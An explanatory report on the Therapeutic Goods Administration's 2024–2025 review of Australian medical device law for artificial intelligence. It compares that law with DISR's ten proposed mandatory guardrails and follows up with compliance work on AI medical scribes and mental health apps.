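# The Therapeutic Goods Administration's AI review and Australia's safe and responsible AI programme

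## 2023 to May 2024: from a discussion paper to a funded review of health law

The Therapeutic Goods Administration (TGA) is the part of Australia's federal health department that regulates medicines, medical devices and biologicals, such as treatments made from human cells and tissues. In 2024 it examined whether its laws were suitable for artificial intelligence. It concluded in *Clarifying and strengthening the regulation of Medical Device Software including Artificial Intelligence* (July 2025) that existing law was largely appropriate, though some parts needed further work.

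The Therapeutic Goods Administration (TGA) took part in the national AI programme because Australia had no general AI law to cover medical AI. The law firm Hogan Lovells wrote in 2023 that an AI system might fall under privacy or consumer law, or under the rules of a particular sector such as therapeutic goods, food or financial services, depending on its use. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources ran the programme, called Safe and Responsible AI. In a 2024 submission to a review of online safety law, the department described its role as leading the coordination of work across government. The TGA still administered the Therapeutic Goods Act 1989 and already regulated AI products that met the Act's definition of a medical device. Any national plan for medical AI had to rely on that Act or put a second set of duties on top of it.

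### How device law treats a diagnostic program

The TGA's consultation paper *Clarifying and strengthening the regulation of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2024) lists the purposes likely to make an AI product a medical device under section 41BD of the Act. A product is likely to qualify if its maker intends it to predict, prevent, diagnose, monitor, treat or relieve an illness, injury or disability, or to forecast its outcome. For example, a program that examines photographs of skin and reports whether a mole is likely to be a melanoma qualifies because its purpose is diagnosis. It would qualify whether it ran on hand-written rules or a large language model, because Australian device law is technology-agnostic and bases duties on a product's purpose and risks. A virtual assistant that only summarises a doctor's notes is outside the definition, even if it uses the same model.

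A weakness of this test is that it depends on what the manufacturer intends, so a company that thinks of its product as a note-taker or a wellness aid may never approach the TGA.

Once the program counts as a device, its risk class determines how much scrutiny it gets before sale. Schedule 2 of the Therapeutic Goods (Medical Devices) Regulations 2002 sets out the classification rules. A device's class generally depends on where in the body it goes and how long it stays in use. For software, it also depends on how serious the disease is and whether a clinician or a consumer receives the result. A melanoma checker for the public would therefore tend to be in a higher class than a tool that helps doctors recognise a mild rash. Devices in higher classes need stronger clinical and technical evidence. Manufacturers certify most devices in Class I, the lowest class, themselves.

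The manufacturer must also show that the program meets the essential principles, the legal requirements for safety and performance in Schedule 1 of the same regulations. For the mole checker, that means providing test data on how well it performs and instructions that warn users of any risk the designers could not remove. Manufacturers may follow an international standard to show this, or use another method where no suitable standard exists yet. The TGA defends this flexibility, arguing that requirements written for particular technologies would encourage a "tick-box" attitude and exclude products that don't fit them. But it leaves developers of unfamiliar kinds of AI uncertain about what evidence will be enough.

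Manufacturers prove all this through conformity assessment. It includes a check of the manufacturer's quality management system, meaning its documented procedures for designing products, controlling risks and correcting faults. The TGA or a recognised overseas regulator can certify that system. Excluding self-certified products, more than 85% of devices supplied in Australia rely on overseas certification. The TGA is reluctant to write its own AI rules largely because a purely Australian requirement could mean extra work for most products on the market.

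The sponsor, the party legally responsible for supplying the program in Australia, then applies to include it in the Australian Register of Therapeutic Goods (ARTG). In general, nobody may import, export or supply a device before it is in the register. The sponsor must hold the manufacturer's evidence or be able to obtain it on request. Monitoring continues after sale, when sponsors must report adverse events and someone has to correct the product if its performance declines. Breaches can lead to civil or criminal penalties.

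All of these duties fall on the manufacturer and the sponsor. The Act was not designed around the clinic that uses the mole checker, and the TGA does not regulate clinical practice. A separate agency, the Australian Health Practitioner Regulation Agency, works with professional boards to keep practitioners trained and fit to practise.

### The 2021 software reforms

The TGA had adapted this system for software before the AI programme began. Rules based on where a device sits in the body are of little help with software that has no physical contact with patients and causes harm by giving wrong information. In 2021 the agency therefore introduced new classification rules for software used in diagnosis or screening. It also added Essential Principle 12.1, which sets specific requirements for programmable devices and for software that is itself a device.

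The new classification rules did not mention prediction or prognosis, so software intended solely for those purposes fell by default into Class I, the lowest class. For example, a program that only estimates a patient's chance of surviving melanoma was in Class I, even though one that diagnoses melanoma could face outside checking. By 2024 the TGA considered this classification inappropriate where a wrong prediction could influence treatment and seriously harm the patient.

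Two further changes in 2021 loosened the rules. The TGA exempted certain clinical decision support software, which helps health professionals decide on a patient's care. Exempt software needs no entry in the ARTG but is still a regulated device, and the TGA can act against it if it proves unsafe. The TGA also excluded a range of other software from device regulation altogether.

The exclusions appear in the Therapeutic Goods (Excluded Goods) Determination 2018, under item numbers that run as far as 14O, which makes fifteen types if the lettering begins at 14A. The TGA had three grounds for them: very low risk, a need to make clear that some products had never been devices, or oversight by someone else. Four of the items show how much depends on the conditions attached:

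- Consumer health products (14B), such as fitness trackers, stay excluded only while the maker does not intend them for clinical practice or for managing a serious disease.
- Digital mental health tools (14E), including apps that deliver cognitive behaviour therapy, must follow established clinical guidelines and display them so that the user can review them.
- Calculators (14L), for instance for drug doses, must use published clinical sources or show their working in a form the user can check. They may not control the delivery of the dose.
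- Laboratory information management systems (14O) may handle samples and data but may not generate new diagnostic results, beyond simple calculations and report comments.

The TGA's reliance on a voluntary accreditation scheme, run by the Australian Commission on Safety and Quality in Health Care, weakened the case for excluding mental health tools. A company could meet the terms of the exclusion without accreditation and face no mandatory device requirements for safety or performance.

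### What DISR asked in June 2023

The government had consulted on AI regulation since March 2022, according to a ministerial submission from the Department of Industry, Science and Resources (DISR) (2026). The consultation that led to the TGA's review began on 1 June 2023, when DISR published a discussion paper, *Safe and Responsible AI in Australia*. In *Safe and responsible AI*, the minister for industry and science, Ed Husic, accepted that some safeguards already existed and said the question was whether they were fit for purpose. He released a scientific report on generative AI the same day.

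Cornwalls' *Mind the Gap* (2023), a law firm's summary, says the discussion paper aimed to find gaps in domestic governance and possible extra mechanisms to fill them. DISR put 20 questions to the public. Cyber Daily's *Australian government releases discussion paper on the responsible use of AI* (2023) quotes the department as calling the extent of existing safeguards the "starting point for considering any response". The department then listed consumer, corporate, criminal and online safety law among the rules already in force.

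DISR also raised the option of a risk-based approach, in which duties would increase with the danger of the use. It suggested reserving the label "high-risk" for impacts that were "systemic, irreversible or perpetual", and gave AI-enabled surgical robots and self-driving cars as examples.

The department recognised that the TGA already governed some AI through its rules for software as a medical device. Research Australia (2023), an alliance of health and medical research organisations, argued in its submission that the TGA was the most appropriate body to govern AI in therapeutic goods, and noted that device regulators already cooperate closely across borders. This was one interested group's view, but it was consistent with the department's starting point, and any proposal for a new AI regulator would have to account for the TGA's existing role in medical devices.

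### The interim response of January 2024

The consultation closed on 4 August 2023 with over 500 submissions, about a fifth of them from individuals. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources also counted 345 people at virtual town halls and more than 200 at roundtables. The government replied on 17 January 2024 with *Safe and Responsible AI in Australia Consultation, Interim Response* (2024). Its central finding was that current regulation did not sufficiently address the risks of AI, particularly in legitimate but high-risk uses and in frontier models, the most capable general systems. It also found that existing laws did too little to prevent harm, and that responses to harm afterwards needed more work.

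The government based its finding on submissions, work across departments and international meetings, and it referred to the regulatory framework as a whole without testing each sector's law. Its main criticism, the lack of prevention, fits medical device law less well than most. A manufacturer of diagnostic software has to produce evidence before supply, while much of the general law that also covers AI applies after someone has suffered a loss. Submissions still raised health concerns. They identified at least ten legal frameworks that might need updating or clarification, and one of the uncertainties was whether the use of AI by health organisations and practitioners could create clinical safety risks. That concern is partly about how people use a product, which is outside the TGA's powers.

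The government adopted the risk-based approach, which submissions broadly supported. Submissions also warned that regulators may not predict risks reliably, that fixed categories miss the context of use, and that general-purpose models have no single use to classify. Some submitters expected companies to underestimate their own risk when assessing themselves. Device law is already risk-based and is open to the same objections, most clearly in Class I.

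The government did not decide what form new law would take. Industry groups wanted amendments to existing laws, or better guidance on them, while consumer and academic groups were more likely to want new laws or a dedicated AI act similar to Europe's. The government promised to consult on mandatory guardrails for high-risk settings, but left open whether they would come through amendments or "a new dedicated legislative framework". The response is also inconsistent about whether there would be mandatory guardrails. In one passage the immediate task is to consider what mandatory safeguards are appropriate, and in another it is to consider whether they are appropriate at all.

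In its response, the government said it would look to use mandatory guardrails that already existed in high-risk settings. This commitment mattered more for the TGA than the argument over an AI act. Medical devices were an obvious candidate, since the response named them among the areas where sector-specific law already affected AI. Someone would have to establish whether the existing requirements were adequate.

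### The money and the mandate

The funding came with the Australian Government's *Budget Measures* (2024), published on 14 May 2024. Digital Health CRC (2024), a health technology research centre, reported that the government set aside $39.9 million over five years from 2023–24 for AI policy and capability. More than half, $21.6 million, went to a reshaped National AI Centre and an AI advisory body. Another $15.7 million over two years was for developing AI policy and for reviewing and strengthening regulation, according to iTnews' *Government tables $40m for "safe and responsible" AI* (2024). The Department of Industry, Science and Resources received $8.5 million over two years to lead the agenda, according to its *Budget 2024-25* (2024). If that came out of the $15.7 million, as the matching two-year term suggests, about $7.2 million remained for the other policy and regulatory work, including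 legal reviews.

According to both of the TGA's papers, the measure called for an immediate review of three priority areas: health and aged care regulation, the Australian Consumer Law, and copyright law. The Department of Health and Aged Care's *Safe and Responsible Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (2024) also includes health, but lists privacy instead of copyright. Treasury took on the consumer law review, and its discussion paper (2024) built on DISR's 2023 consultation.

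According to the TGA, the measure called for a review of a field of law and did not single out the agency. The health department divided the work, taking health and aged care law in general and leaving therapeutic goods, including software that is a medical device, to the TGA. The TGA's share covered the 1989 Act and the instruments made under it, including the device regulations, the advertising code and the 2018 list of exclusions.

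The wording of the mandate also shaped the work. In January the government had promised to clarify and strengthen existing laws. The Budget measure repeated the phrase, and the TGA put it in the titles of its consultation paper and final report. The TGA was therefore reviewing laws it administers, under a mandate to improve them. It knew those laws well and had monitored the 2021 exclusions since they began, but given that mandate it was unlikely to conclude that device law was the wrong tool for AI.

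The TGA's review did not cover privacy, cybersecurity or clinical practice because the agency has no power over them. For a hospital thinking of buying the melanoma program, the TGA's review would have covered whether the program was fit to be on the market, and the department's review would have covered how doctors should use it.

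## September 2024: ten proposed guardrails and how medical device law compares with them

Four months after the Budget, the Department of Industry, Science and Resources (DISR) published *Safe and responsible AI in Australia* (2024), which proposes a definition of high-risk AI, ten mandatory guardrails and three options for making them law. The TGA would compare its own law with these guardrails. According to *AI and Healthcare*, a summary by the law firm MinterEllison, the paper appeared on 5 September 2024, a week before the TGA opened its own consultation. DISR put the Budget money for clarifying and strengthening existing laws at $4.2 million.

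DISR wrote that Australia's regulatory system was "not fit for purpose" for the distinct risks of AI. It repeated the January complaint that existing laws do too little to prevent harm, and added that many put duties on the businesses that use AI instead of those that build it. Neither complaint fits medical device law well. DISR itself cited therapeutic goods as a regime with safety duties before sale, and most duties under device law fall on the manufacturer.

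### Which AI would count as high-risk

DISR proposed six principles for judging whether a known or foreseeable use of AI was high-risk. Five cover the risk of harm to a person's human rights, to their physical or mental health or safety, to their legal position or something of similar importance, to groups of people, and to the economy, society, environment or rule of law. The sixth covers how severe and widespread those harms would be. Organisations would consider all six together and decide for themselves whether a use was high-risk. For example, a program that decides whether a job applicant is suitable would be high-risk, while one that pre-fills payroll information from attendance records probably would not.

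The melanoma checker would almost certainly count as high-risk, because a missed cancer harms the patient's health. It might also fall under the principle on harm to groups if it worked less well on dark skin. DISR gave a comparable example of an AI-driven pulse oximeter that overestimated blood oxygen in patients with darker skin, who then received too little treatment. Device law covers a narrower range of harms, but scrutiny increases with the device's class. DISR's definition has a single threshold, and a system that crosses it would face all ten guardrails, although the department said they would need tailoring to each system's risks.

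Two submissions criticised the definition. In *Safe and Responsible AI in Australia* (2024), written for the Human Technology Institute at the University of Technology Sydney, Farthing, Perry and colleagues pointed out that "high-risk AI" has no generally understood meaning. They wanted the law to base the definition on human rights obligations and to let companies ask an independent authority to review their self-assessments. In *Regulating AI in high-risk settings* (2024), the Productivity Commission, the government's independent economic research body, objected to measuring AI against a world without risk. It argued that a diagnostic tool should be compared with a health practitioner working without one, a comparison that matters most in rural areas short of skilled staff. None of DISR's six principles covers a system's benefits, which the Human Technology Institute also recommended adding.

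### General-purpose models

The second category of high-risk AI was general-purpose models, which people can use or adapt for many purposes. DISR reasoned that nobody can foresee all the risks of such a model, and that once a harm is foreseeable it may be too late to prevent. It therefore proposed to apply guardrails to all general-purpose models. This is inconsistent with an earlier passage in the paper, which limits the category to "advanced, highly-capable" models. DISR also asked whether a narrower test would be better, such as a threshold for computing power or advice from a scientific panel.

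Developers of these models would also have had to test them adversarially, meaning that testers try to provoke dangerous behaviour. Anyone training a large state-of-the-art model with potentially dangerous capabilities would have had to disclose the training run to the government. The Productivity Commission opposed rules of this kind because it thought that rules based on hypothetical harms would either fail or cost too much. It preferred to wait for real risks to emerge.

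Whether medical device law applies to an AI developer depends on the purpose the developer intends for its product. If a company builds a dermatology chatbot on another company's language model, the chatbot's maker is a manufacturer. In guidance from September 2023, which DISR quoted, the TGA expects manufacturers to show the sources and quality of the text used to train and test the model. The company that trained the underlying model has no obligations to the TGA if it never intended a medical use. DISR made the general point that existing laws may not reach developers further up the supply chain. Applying that point to medical chatbots is an inference from comparing device law with the proposed guardrails, but this gap is probably the largest difference between them.

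### What the guardrails would require

DISR divided the duties between developers, who design, build, train, adapt or combine AI, and deployers, who supply or use it to provide a product or service. The company that built the melanoma checker would be a developer, the clinic using it would be a deployer, and patients would have no duties. A sponsor that only supplied the checker in Australia would also seem to be a deployer under DISR's wording.

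Before sale, the developer would have to set up and publish an accountability process, identify and reduce risks, check the quality and origin of its data, and test the program against measurable standards. It would also have to design the program so that people could oversee it and step in where necessary, and undergo a conformity assessment to show that it had met the guardrails. DISR left open whether the developer, an outside body or a regulator would do the assessment.

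The clinic's duties would begin when it started using the program. It would have to train the staff who oversee the program, tell patients when AI contributes to decisions about them, and monitor the program and report problems to the developer. It would also have to give anyone harmed a way to complain or challenge the result, a duty DISR assigned to deployers alone. Both the clinic and the developer would keep records, and retraining the program or making other significant changes could trigger a new conformity assessment.

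### How the TGA matched them to device law

The TGA compared each guardrail with existing device law and published the result as an attachment to its July 2025 report. It had already explained the comparison to 148 people at two webinars held jointly with DISR to support the guardrails consultation. The TGA did not grade how closely the law matched each guardrail. The grades in the last column of the table come from comparing the TGA's answers with DISR's descriptions.

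| Guardrail | What the TGA cites in device law | Fit, from comparing the texts |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Accountability process | Quality management system; penalties for breaches | Partial: no duty cited to publish the process |
| 2. Risk management | Quality management system; essential principles on identifying and reducing risk | Close |
| 3. Data governance and security | Essential principles for software; rules on data quality | Partial: no duty cited to disclose data sources |
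| 4. Testing and monitoring | Test data and clinical evidence before supply; monitoring afterwards | Close |
| 5. Human oversight | General risk management; power to set conditions of supply | Loose |
| 6. Telling people about AI | Labels and instructions for use | Loose |
| 7. Contesting outcomes | Adverse event reports, recalls and penalties | Loose |
| 8. Sharing information along the supply chain | General risk management; TGA power to share information with other authorities | Partial |
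| 9. Record keeping | Duty to keep safety and performance information; TGA monitoring powers | Close |
| 10. Conformity assessment | Conformity assessment; certification by the TGA or an overseas body | Close, except for self-certified devices |

The guardrails match medical device law most closely where they resemble ordinary product safety rules. For risk management, DISR wanted organisations to identify risks, remove them where possible and contain what was left, and the essential principles set much the same sequence. The testing requirements are also close. However, DISR's example for this guardrail was a facial recognition system whose developer would have to test its accuracy for different social groups, and the TGA's answer does not mention groups. Under the general rules, a manufacturer could treat poor performance on dark skin as a risk to reduce, but the TGA's comparison does not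 address this specifically.

For record keeping, manufacturers and sponsors must hold information on a device's safety and performance while they supply it, and the TGA can compel them to cooperate with its reviews. These rules cover most of what DISR asked of developers, but not the records it wanted deployers to keep about how they used the system.

Medical device law is a weaker match for the guardrail on human oversight. DISR wanted the person overseeing a system to understand its limits and be able to interpret its output. Where continuous supervision was impractical, DISR said developers should let a person review and reverse the system's decisions. The TGA answered with almost the same text it used for risk management, and added that it can impose conditions on products in the ARTG. Its argument is partly reasonable, because a manufacturer has to deal with any danger that a lack of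 supervision creates in a device. But nothing the TGA cited requires a manufacturer to provide for human review in every high-risk device, or a clinic to have someone qualified to do it.

The guardrail on telling people about AI would require organisations to inform people when AI made or informed a decision about them, tell them when they were dealing directly with an AI system, and use their best efforts to make AI-generated content detectable. The TGA pointed to requirements for instructions for safe operation, warnings about risks, and measures that let users check that a device is working as intended. A manufacturer could meet all of these without mentioning AI. Instructions also go to the person operating the device, who may be a doctor, while DISR wanted the patient to know as well.

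The TGA weakened its own answer by reporting that, in many cases, users do not know that a product contains AI or that AI is running in their clinical work. It also said that telling patients a factory used AI for quality control in making a medicine would be unlikely to make them safer. That is a fair objection to labelling every use of AI, but a much weaker one to labelling a program that helps diagnose cancer.

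The two agencies had different problems in mind when they wrote about contesting outcomes. DISR wanted each deployer to have an internal complaints process, make someone responsible for handling complaints, and give the people affected enough information to make a meaningful challenge. The TGA cited its public system for reporting adverse events, its recall procedures and the penalties for unsafe products. Suppose the melanoma checker tells a patient that a mole is harmless, and she disagrees. Reporting it could help the TGA notice that the program is missing cancers and eventually remove it from the market, but nothing in the TGA's answer would oblige the clinic to look at her mole again.

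Medical device law partly covers the guardrail on supply-chain transparency. DISR expected developers to tell deployers about training data and key design decisions, and deployers to report failures back. Under existing law, manufacturers must disclose information where withholding it would create a risk. The TGA also cited its power to share information with other governments and authorities, but the guardrail was about sharing between businesses.

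The TGA's account of conformity assessment describes more outside checking than some AI devices receive, although this guardrail seems the easiest to match because DISR and the TGA use the same term. The TGA described assessment and certification of quality management systems for "all manufacturers of medical devices", but acknowledged elsewhere in the same report that predictive software needs no independent check before sale. This does not necessarily breach the guardrail, because DISR allowed self-assessment. DISR's call for reassessment after retraining also poses a difficulty, because the TGA conceded that no one has yet tested its framework on devices that change constantly.

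The TGA also limited the comparison in a footnote, which listed seven guardrails (1, 2, 4, 5, 6, 7 and 8) that extend beyond the manufacturer's control of a product into its use. It wrote that the Australian Health Practitioner Regulation Agency and the Australian Commission on Safety and Quality in Health Care would supplement device law in these areas by regulating clinical practice. This answers some of the objections about patients and clinics, but only in principle, because the TGA did not say which body's rules would meet which guardrail. The comparison shows that device law covers much of what DISR asked of developers, but for deployers the TGA mostly refers the reader to other agencies.

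### Three ways to make the guardrails law

DISR's first option was to amend existing laws sector by sector, with each agency adding any missing guardrails to its own legislation or guidance. DISR noted that duties before sale would be possible only where existing law already allowed them, and again gave therapeutic goods as an example. The TGA could therefore have continued its review and filled the gaps itself. DISR's main worry was that agencies could apply the guardrails inconsistently, and that some might give AI a low priority or lack the expertise.

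The second option was framework legislation, a single law that would have defined high-risk AI and the guardrails but had no force until other laws referred to it. Parliament would have had to amend the Therapeutic Goods Act, for instance, before the guardrails bound a manufacturer. The TGA would then have enforced them with its existing penalties. DISR expected agencies to adopt the common text unless they had compelling reasons to vary it, so the TGA would have kept its role but lost some control over the wording. This option would have made definitions consistent but left any gaps in regulators' powers.

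The third option was a standalone AI act, with enforceable duties across the economy and an independent AI regulator, either new or an existing body with wider powers. This could have given the maker of the melanoma checker two regulators and two sets of duties. To avoid that, DISR proposed letting a sector's law take precedence where it met or exceeded the act's standards. It pointed to Canada's AI bill, which excluded medical devices, and wrote that an Australian act could exclude businesses already subject to the TGA's rules for software-based devices, but it did not commit to doing so.

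The TGA's comparison would have mattered most under this third option, because an exemption would have depended on showing that device law was equivalent. On the texts alone, the case for exempting devices is strong on testing and risk management but weak on oversight, disclosure and complaints. The exemption would not have covered AI that the TGA does not regulate, so a mental health app excluded from device law could have fallen under the AI act if it was high-risk. Under the other two options, someone would first have had to bring the app back under device law or find another law to cover it.

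### What submissions said about the options

The Productivity Commission ruled out a standalone act. It expected regulators' responsibilities to overlap and costs to rise for developers, deployers and users, and it doubted that courts could apply an interpretation from, say, competition law to health care. It preferred to check whether existing rules were adequate, amend them if they were not, and write new ones only if the benefits exceeded the costs. It responded to DISR's concern that some regulators would neglect AI by saying that governments could fund them properly. They could, but the first option would then depend on money that the proposals paper did not offer. The Commission later recommended reserving the guardrails for harms that neither existing law nor new technology-neutral rules could handle, according to techpartner.news' *Productivity Commission calls for less regulation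 to drive AI adoption*.

The Human Technology Institute considered either framework legislation or a standalone act suitable, if carefully drafted. Farthing and colleagues focused on enforcement, noting that a standalone act would have its own enforceable provisions, while framework legislation would depend on reforms to existing laws. They also proposed that whoever makes a decision using AI should be liable for it unless they can show that someone else was responsible. In health care, this would put the burden of proof on the hospital instead of the injured patient, which device law does not do. One of the four authors, Edward Santow, sat on the temporary expert group that advised the government on high-risk AI, so the institute was closer to the proposals than most of those commenting on them.

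ASIC, the corporate and financial services regulator, preferred the first two options in *Introducing mandatory guardrails for AI in high-risk settings* (2024), arguing that they would make clear which regulator was responsible for what, with little overlap. It accepted that a standalone act might deal with AI supply chains more efficiently. The Reserve Bank of Australia took no side in its *Response to the Proposal Paper for Introducing Mandatory Guardrails for AI* (2024), but asked for more detail on how each option would affect existing frameworks.

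Consumer and public-interest groups supported a standalone act, as they had in 2023. *Proposals Paper for Introducing Mandatory Guardrails for AI in High-Risk Settings* (2024), by the communications consumer body ACCAN, called for an act that would set a default baseline for government and business, with extra rules for particular sectors where necessary and a well-resourced regulator to enforce them. *Submission to the proposal for mandatory guardrails for AI in high-risk settings* (2024), by the think tank Per Capita, called for an AI Commissioner who could regulate across the whole economy.

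Health bodies were more concerned with who would write the rules for medicine. Research Australia (2024) supported the first option, with general principles for the whole of government and the details left to the regulator closest to each industry. For health it again chose the TGA, because the agency's device framework already covers AI. The Australian Medical Association (AMA), which represents doctors, asked DISR for mandatory AI standards for health care and a dedicated governance body that included practising clinicians and consumers. In a submission to the health department's review, the AMA (2024) described health care as a high-risk sector in which regulation should vary with the risk of each application. Device law already varies regulation with risk, but it has no equivalent of the governance body, and the AMA's proposal would also cover AI that is not a device.

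Device companies worried about Australia adding its own rules. The Medical Technology Association of Australia (2024) told the TGA's consultation that following the International Medical Device Regulators Forum, through which national regulators coordinate their requirements, would avoid duplication and extra burden. It also asked the TGA to consult substantially with industry before changing anything.

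## 2024 to 2026: what the TGA review found and what followed

The TGA based its review mainly on consultation. It held 14 targeted sessions with 305 participants, including software developers, doctors, consumer representatives and its own expert advisers. It also ran the two joint webinars with DISR on the guardrails. A public consultation from 12 September to 20 October 2024 drew 53 written responses. The report went to the government in December 2024, according to TGA official Harradine (2026) in *Software and AI compliance and reforms*. The TGA published it on 25 July 2025.

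This method could show where people found the law confusing but could not measure how often AI products harm patients. The main conclusion, that the framework is largely appropriate for AI, matches what respondents told the agency. In the TGA's summary of the consultation, 91% considered the existing framework robust and flexible enough. If all 53 answered, that is about 48 respondents, some of them companies that the TGA regulates. Smaller shares thought the essential principles (64%) and the classification rules (61%) were still appropriate.

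### The health department's parallel review

The TGA's review left out privacy, cybersecurity and clinical practice. The health department's review covered some of these topics, along with the laws behind Medicare, subsidised medicines, electronic health records, private health insurance and aged care. Privacy law and professional standards were still the responsibility of other bodies, so the two reviews together did not cover everything that affects a patient.

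The Department of Health and Aged Care received 69 formal submissions and concluded, much like the TGA, that its laws could largely accommodate AI with minor amendments. For example, some secrecy offences apply only when information passes to or from a person, so someone might use an AI model to get around them.

Of the respondents who answered the relevant questions, 88% said a person should always be involved in decisions or care, and over 70% wanted an Australian body dedicated to AI in health care. The department called for national policy leadership but did not propose a new body.

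The department identified a gap in the regulation of products outside the TGA's scope, such as medical scribes and some wearable devices, and suggested that economy-wide guardrails could cover them. In its 2025 National AI Plan, the government chose to rely on existing regulators instead, so there was no law to put the suggestion into effect.

### What the TGA left alone

In three of its 14 findings, the TGA advised against changing the law for now. The agency left the essential principles unchanged, although respondents wanted to know how to apply them to generative AI, open datasets and labelling. It proposed guidance with worked examples and said amendments might be necessary later.

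The decision to keep the classification rules is harder to defend. Software intended only for prediction stays in the lowest risk class, despite the TGA's earlier doubts. Respondents warned that such predictions increasingly determine whether someone gets treatment, and 76% wanted a future review. The TGA deferred that review until it had more information and other countries were considering a similar change.

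The Medical Technology Association of Australia (MTAA) opposed reclassification in *TGA consultation* (2024). It argued that the existing rules for diagnostic software already cover predictions, because a prediction is a form of diagnostic information. There is still a gap in practice, because the TGA applies the rules and treats predictive software as low-risk.

The TGA also rejected separate requirements for large language models, generative AI and other subtypes, reasoning that each has almost unlimited uses and that the risk depends on the use. In the health department's consultation, however, more than 55% of answers favoured special treatment for generative AI, mainly because of its uncontrolled inputs and outputs and the errors and bias in its training data.

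### What the TGA wanted to look at again

Five findings called for another look at the law. The first concerned the words "manufacturer" and "sponsor". Software developers often don't recognise themselves as manufacturers, and a doctor may carry out a manufacturing activity as part of ordinary practice. The sponsor can also be unclear when an overseas company offers an app through a platform based in Australia.

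The definition of "supply" poses a similar problem. A clinic might use the melanoma checker through a web browser while the program runs on a server overseas. Nobody ships anything, and the TGA may have no jurisdiction over the server. The agency wanted to make sure the Act properly covers this kind of access.

Another finding concerned who is responsible for what an AI system does. Offences in the Act apply to a "person", and some are strict liability offences, for which a prosecutor need not prove fault or intent. If a clinic's AI system breaches the Act without anyone at the clinic knowing, the current wording may make the wrong party liable.

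The TGA reported that health professionals wanted manufacturers and sponsors to be legally responsible for a product's safety and performance. They accepted that their own job was to understand its risks and know how to verify its output. Some developers thought health providers should validate products, but these developers also limited access to information about their training data, which would make validation hard for a clinic.

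The MTAA answered "no" on whether the definitions needed review, and preferred guidance instead. But it also asked for a clearer definition of "supply" for open-source software and online platforms, so its position was closer to the TGA's than that answer suggests.

The TGA also wanted to review advertising rules and product information, because 71% of respondents wanted to know more about therapeutic goods and how the agency assesses them. Consumers and clinicians asked whether a device used AI and what data its maker had trained it on. The MTAA opposed compulsory AI labels, arguing that they would burden low-risk products and treat AI differently from other software with the same risks. It suggested identifying AI devices in the ARTG instead. The TGA has since published a list of AI-enabled devices in the register. The list is useful to a hospital buyer, but a patient would need to know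 the product's name and think to look it up.

The remaining finding in this group was that the exclusion of digital mental health tools was no longer appropriate and needed urgent review.

### Why the TGA chose to follow other regulators

The last of the 14 findings was that Australia should respond to developments in comparable countries, and to specific risks as they appear, instead of acting first. The TGA favoured this approach because Australia is a small market that relies heavily on overseas certification, and because international standards for AI devices were still changing. The US regulator had approved 950 AI-enabled devices by August 2024, so it had far more products to learn from.

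Ninety-five per cent of respondents favoured keeping Australian rules in line with those of comparable countries as far as possible. The MTAA said Australia made up about 2% of the global health care market and warned that companies might not bother to supply products here if local rules added to their costs. Some industry respondents recommended being "reactive" instead of "proactive", and the TGA used almost the same wording in its finding.

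The disadvantage is that a known problem can go unfixed until someone else acts, as with predictive software. If every small regulator waits, the timing depends on a few large ones. Britain's medicines and devices regulator, the MHRA, has since published *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026), which recommends a future framework that Australia can consider.

### Digital scribes

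Digital scribes, which listen to a consultation and draft the doctor's notes, show how poor compliance and unclear law can overlap. In newsGP's *Little oversight*, a news report from the general practitioners' college, 40% of readers said they regularly used a digital scribe.

Under the TGA's current guidance, a scribe that only records what happens in a consultation is doing administrative work and is not a medical device, but one that proposes a diagnosis falls within the Act. For example, a patient might tell her doctor that she is tired and always thirsty, and the doctor might order a blood test. A scribe can write this down without being a device. If it adds that she may have diabetes, which the doctor never mentioned, it is proposing a diagnosis. The TGA applies the same reasoning to billing and medical codes. A scribe may match a code to a condition the doctor named, but deducing the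 condition is a device function.

A supplier's marketing can also make a product a medical device. A scribe that only summarises becomes one if the company claims it guides diagnosis. A disclaimer such as "not for diagnosis" doesn't exempt a product with an "insights" button that suggests diagnoses.

In the 2025 report, developers said their scribes only summarised notes, but users said the products often proposed diagnoses or treatments. The TGA concluded that companies may have been supplying these scribes in breach of the Act. Regulating these companies required no new law. They had either misunderstood the existing law or ignored it, and many doctors did not know it might apply.

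A legal gap remains around scribes that never suggest anything. Such a scribe could leave an allergy out of the notes and harm the patient without meeting the definition of a device. The doctor is supposed to catch the mistake, but the TGA reported that some users check less carefully after a brief trial. This gap explains why the health department treated scribes as outside device law while the TGA suspected that many were inside it, since each description fits some products.

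In its guidance, the TGA treats a tool that drafts discharge letters as administrative partly because the tool does not decide what is relevant in the patient's record. Any summary of a long record leaves something out, so a supplier may find it hard to tell whether its product meets that condition.

The TGA followed up with a voluntary survey of about 100 scribe suppliers and received 40 responses. It then examined 12 of the most widely used products. Eight had functions likely to make them medical devices, two needed more information and two were unlikely to be devices, according to Information Age's *AI medical scribes could face Australian regulatory hurdle* (2026). *AI Scribes Facing Strict Medical Device Rules* (Yesil, 2026), a short blog post, adds that no supplier had registered its product as a medical device. These results are strong evidence of a problem among the market leaders,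 but they don't show how common it is across all of the roughly 100 suppliers, most of whom didn't reply to the survey.

A supplier whose scribe is a medical device can remove the function that makes it one, apply for inclusion in the ARTG, or stop supplying the product. The scribe may also qualify for the 2021 exemption for clinical decision support software. To qualify, it must only make recommendations to a health professional, must not analyse information from another medical device, and must show how it produced each recommendation. The last condition may be difficult for scribes built on language models to meet, since the TGA found that the basis for their suggestions was not always clear. Lyrebird Health, which sells a scribe, warned in *TGA Regulation and AI Scribes* that the exemption guidance was under review because of amendments taking effect on 1 November 2026.

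At a conference in August 2026, Tracey Duffy, who heads the TGA's product quality division, announced a move to compliance action on AI scribes. The Medical Republic's *TGA flags compliance action on AI scribes as review finds safety concerns* (2026) quoted her as saying that action could follow over the next 12 months. She had found suppliers adding functions beyond a scribe's original purpose and failing to monitor their products in use. The TGA had publicly described some scribes as potentially unlawful more than a year earlier.

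### Mental health tools

Work on the exclusion for digital mental health tools has moved more slowly, although it was the only part of the law the TGA called urgent. Calls for a review came mostly from outside industry. In the TGA's summary, 62% of consumer and health professional respondents were concerned about the exclusion, particularly where people use these tools without a clinician. Harradine later said the figure was 62% of all respondents, which would mean broader support for a review. The MTAA thought the exclusion should stay.

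Harradine added that the voluntary standards the TGA had relied on apply to services, not to the software itself. The TGA had also found only a few tools that met every condition of the exclusion, while people in the sector still believed it covered all of them. Some of these products may therefore already be unregistered medical devices, as with the scribes. Removing the exclusion would make the law clearer, but the TGA could act against such products without waiting for that.

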